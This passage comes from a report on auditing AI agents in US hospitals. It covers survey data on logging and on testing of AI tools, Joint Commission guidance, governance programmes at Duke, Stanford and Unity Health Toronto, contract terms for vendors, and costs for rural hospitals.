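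Even an occasional unapproved agent is a problem for an audit. If the IT department doesn't know about it, nobody will ask its vendor to keep logs, or to stop deleting them after a patient is injured.

Appointing a chief AI officer doesn't seem to prevent staff from deploying agents without IT approval. In organisations with a chief AI officer, 73% of leaders reported that staff could do this, compared with 54% in organisations with a chief information officer. Chief AI officers may find more unapproved tools, or organisations that use a lot of AI may be more likely to appoint one.

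Hospitals' methods for giving agents logins and permissions are also immature. In the same survey, 37% described their approach as ad hoc or unapproved, and only 17% thought their existing approach to identity was enough without changes. Yet 86% were confident that they could see what their agents were doing or soon would be able to, a figure that includes hospitals that only plan to have this ability.

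The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group that advises US healthcare on cybersecurity, recommends giving each agent a unique identity with documented capabilities and limits, and managing its credentials as strictly as those of privileged service accounts (Imprivata, 2026). Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, goes further in an interview for *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026), suggesting credentials that let an agent do one task for a specified time. Imprivata profits from such advice, but the advice is good because an auditor can't reliably attribute a query to an agent that shares a login.

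### How quickly organisations can produce a record

Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) gives the full results of the survey Balonis cited, in which 459 professionals estimated how long they would need to produce a complete record of the data their AI systems had accessed. Kiteworks sells software for exchanging sensitive data.

| Time needed | Share of respondents |
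|---|---|
| Up to an hour | 17% |
| Up to one business day | 33% |
| Up to a week | 40% |
| Could not produce one | 10% |

Half needed more than a business day, but 90% expected to manage within a week. That is fast enough for most lawsuits, but too slow when a hospital discovers an agent has been reading the wrong kidney results and needs to find the other affected patients before their next dose.

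About three quarters of respondents said they could not trace an AI output to its source data (72%), log which model version had produced it (74%) or reconstruct the source records on demand (75%). These abilities closely match the audit questions about inputs, versions and models.

The survey is weak evidence about hospitals in particular. Only 8% of respondents, about 37 people, worked in healthcare, and almost all respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Healthcare scored slightly above average for both data security and AI governance, so the results don't suggest that hospitals are worse than other organisations.

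Kiteworks' figures also conflict. Its report gives the share unable to produce a record within a business day as 50% in some places and 73% in others. Only 29% of respondents said their organisation generated logs of AI data access. An organisation without such logs could hardly produce a complete record in a day, so some respondents who said theirs could were probably too optimistic.

### Do hospitals test their AI tools?

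Paige Nong and colleagues published a study of US hospitals' predictive models in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. According to a University of Minnesota summary, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that developed their own tools tested them locally more often than those using their EHR vendor's models.

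Newer federal figures show some improvement. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) uses the American Hospital Association's surveys and separately counts the hospitals that tested all or most of their models.

| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | At least some models, 2024 |
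|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 74% |
| Monitoring after introduction | Not asked | 58% | 79% |

The 82% figure includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The stricter figure matters more to patients, because the model used in their care may not have been tested.

Some respondents did not know whether their hospital carried out these checks, including 15% for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for monitoring. Chief executives had been asked to pass the survey to whoever knew most about the hospital's IT. If that person doesn't know whether anyone tested a model, an investigator may have trouble finding the results. Only about half of hospitals responded, and hospitals with better-organised IT may have been more likely to respond.

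Three quarters of hospitals using predictive AI said that several groups or people were accountable for evaluating it. A dedicated committee or task force was the most common (66%), and IT staff were the least common (41%). A committee without IT staff may approve an agent without finding out what it logs. AJMC (2026) cites an industry analysis that found a much lower level of oversight, with only 18% of health systems using AI having formal governance structures. The analysis may have used a stricter definition, since a committee can exist without written policies or the skills to assess a product.

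Test results don't show which data a tool used for a particular patient. But hospitals that monitor a tool need to store at least some of its outputs, and they could record the inputs and the tool's version with those outputs.

### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. The Joint Commission calls it an initial, high-level document, and it is not binding. The guidance has seven elements (Becker's Hospital Review, *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations*). Three are especially relevant to audits.

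The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to validate a tool locally before using it and to keep monitoring its performance, fitting this work to their resources, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. They recommend closer monitoring for tools that have more influence on patient care, and they advise hospitals to agree with vendors on who does what before buying.

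The guidance recommends that hospitals encrypt patient data, restrict access to it and sign agreements that limit what vendors may do with it. It also recommends a right to audit vendors, but only on data protection. A hospital that copied this right into a contract might therefore be entitled to inspect a vendor's security but not to see the text that the vendor's agent read.

Hospitals should report safety incidents involving AI confidentially, for example to a patient safety organisation, which collects reports from many providers. If one hospital reported that the enoxaparin agent had not reconsidered a dose after a blood test result was corrected, others using the agent could look for the same problem. As with injury reports to the FDA, the hospital can describe the failure accurately only if it kept the original result.

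In 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on the guidance, and CHAI released playbooks to help hospitals put it into practice. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the five areas that the certification covers:

- governance;
- data management;
- reducing risk and bias;
- monitoring and validation;
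- transparency, education and training.

None of these areas specifically covers records of individual decisions, although an assessor could ask for such records as part of monitoring or data management. The certification covers the hospital's processes and does not validate individual products, as 24x7 notes. A certified hospital could therefore still use an agent that keeps poor logs. The certification would be much more useful to auditors if assessors picked one recent AI recommendation at random and asked the hospital to reconstruct it.

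### Duke, Stanford and Unity Health Toronto

Some large hospitals had started overseeing AI well before the guidance appeared. Duke Health in North Carolina set up a committee in 2021 for algorithms that support clinical decisions, and was managing 52 models when its staff described the system in 2022. Each model passes through four stages:

1. Its developers build it and test it on past data.
2. It runs silently on live data, without affecting care.
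3. A limited group of clinicians uses it, so that the hospital can measure whether it helps.
4. It goes into general use, with continued monitoring.

At Duke, a committee reviews the evidence before a model moves to the next stage, so an auditor could find out who approved a model for use and on what grounds. If Duke adopts ClinGuard, it would add a record of each action an agent takes.

Stanford Health Care in California assesses whether a proposed tool would be fair, useful and reliable. Its staff simulate how many patients would benefit, given the number of alerts clinicians have time to act on, estimate the costs and look for ethical conflicts. They published six such assessments in 2024, and two of the tools had moved on to planning and implementation. Once a tool is in use, they monitor whether it runs properly, remains accurate and still benefits patients or staff. Each monitoring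 plan names the person who must act if a measurement goes wrong, which makes it easier for an investigator to find out who should have noticed a problem.

Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, developed CHARTWatch, which warns staff at St. Michael's Hospital when a patient on a general medical ward is likely to deteriorate. The developers first ran it silently, without showing clinicians its scores. They then compared its live performance with the silent test, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 in the silent test and 0.76 over its first 19 months in use. They also tracked how often the system was offline and whether staff followed the agreed response to an alert.

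One reported difficulty was a change in how the laboratory measured an important blood test. An auditor who knew only the model's version would not have known that the same test result now meant something different. The hospital later found that unexpected deaths had fallen after it introduced CHARTWatch, but this was not a randomised trial, so other changes in care may have contributed.

All three programmes are organised around models, which works well for a tool with a fixed list of inputs, like CHARTWatch, but less well for an agent that chooses its own inputs. The MedLog pilot came closer to recording every decision, though not for treatment recommendations.

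### What to ask EHR and AI vendors for

Few hospitals can get all their AI logs from one company. Richwine and colleagues found that among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, 85% had tools from third parties and 61% had tools from their EHR vendor. Among hospitals using AI for clinical decision support, 41% had tools from both. About half of all hospitals using AI also had tools they developed themselves, and they have to build the logging for those tools. The researchers think these were mostly adaptations of commercial models.

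An EHR vendor is well placed to log an agent's work because it controls the patient database, the agent's software and the screen where the doctor approves a dose. But EHR vendors publish little about what their agents' logs contain. Epic, the largest US vendor, shares most of its technical documentation only with customers.

A hospital can test an agent's record-keeping before buying it. Staff create a fictional patient with a creatinine of 1.1, ask the agent for a dose, and then correct the result to 2.1. A week later, they ask the vendor for the full record of the recommendation. If the record lacks the original 1.1, the exact model version, or the name of the doctor who asked, the product isn't ready for a decision that could injure someone.

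The contract should then require the vendor to keep producing such records. These terms cover the main gaps:

| Subject | What to require | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | A full copy of each decision record, delivered within a day in a format the hospital can search | The hospital has the dose but not the creatinine the agent read |
| Model changes | Advance notice, and the version in every record | The hospital can't tell which patients a faulty version treated |
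| Retention | Storage until patients can no longer sue, and an immediate stop to deletion on request | The vendor deletes the log before the patient complains |
| Suppliers | The same duties for the developer of the underlying model | The vendor has no right to obtain the written reasoning |
| End of contract | Delivery of all records before the service closes | The records disappear when the vendor is sold or goes bankrupt |

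Hospitals also need to check that vendors comply. In Kiteworks' survey, 27% of organisations either had not evaluated whether AI vendors trained models on their data or relied on the vendor's written assurance. A vendor's promise to keep logs also needs checking, and repeating the test with the fictional patient once a year would take a few hours.

### Can small and rural hospitals afford this?

A rural hospital with 20 beds may have one or two people running all its IT. It can't set up a committee like Duke's, and it has little power to change a large vendor's standard contract. If logging rules made AI too expensive for such hospitals, their patients could go without useful tools. Bettelheim notes that rural hospitals with tight budgets and overworked staff may need AI most but could be especially vulnerable to its risks.

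In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in multi-hospital systems, according to Chang and colleagues. Small, rural and independent hospitals were also less likely to test their models locally. The gap in adoption is narrower for generative AI. In 2025, critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was not statistically significant. Small hospitals are therefore acquiring generative AI without the staff that large hospitals have to oversee it.

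Auditing AI decisions is expensive mainly because it takes expertise to choose a product, negotiate the contract, read the logs and notice when something is wrong. Storage costs little, since even a busy hospital's decision records for a year can fit on a laptop. Hospitals can share much of the experts' work. A regional network or state hospital association could test an agent once for all its members and negotiate one contract. Health AI Partnership, a US collaboration, already runs a network to help organisations with fewer resources adopt AI safely.

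Sharing data also makes monitoring more effective. Suppose an agent's rate of dosing errors doubles from 2% to 4%, and a small hospital uses it 60 times in three months. The hospital would expect about one error at the old rate and two at the new one, so it could easily miss the change. Across fifty such hospitals, the expected number of errors would rise from 60 to 120, which would be obvious in the combined figures.

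Legislators could also place more of the duty on vendors. A vendor can build good logging once and spread the cost over all its customers. Otherwise, hundreds of hospitals would have to negotiate for it separately. The EU's AI Act requires providers to build logging into high-risk systems. In the United States, by contrast, ONC is ending EHR vendors' duty to disclose details of their AI tools.

A vendor should not hold the only copy of the decision records, though, because it may be a defendant when a patient sues. A small hospital that can't run its own log store could use one operated by its regional network, and public money could pay for it. The federal Rural Health Transformation Program is giving states $50 billion over five years, and states are already using some of it to deploy AI. According to Bettelheim, some states, including Utah and Missouri, are also focusing on risk management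 and security training. A state could require any AI vendor paid from these funds to deliver complete decision records to a shared store.

Some tasks still have to stay with the hospital, because only its own staff can keep a list of the agents in use, make sure that corrected laboratory results reach those agents, and save the record when a patient is hurt. This work is manageable for a hospital with two or three agents. A hospital that can't do it should limit AI to tasks that a clinician can check on the spot, such as drafting notes, and leave dosing agents to hospitals that can investigate the agents' mistakes.
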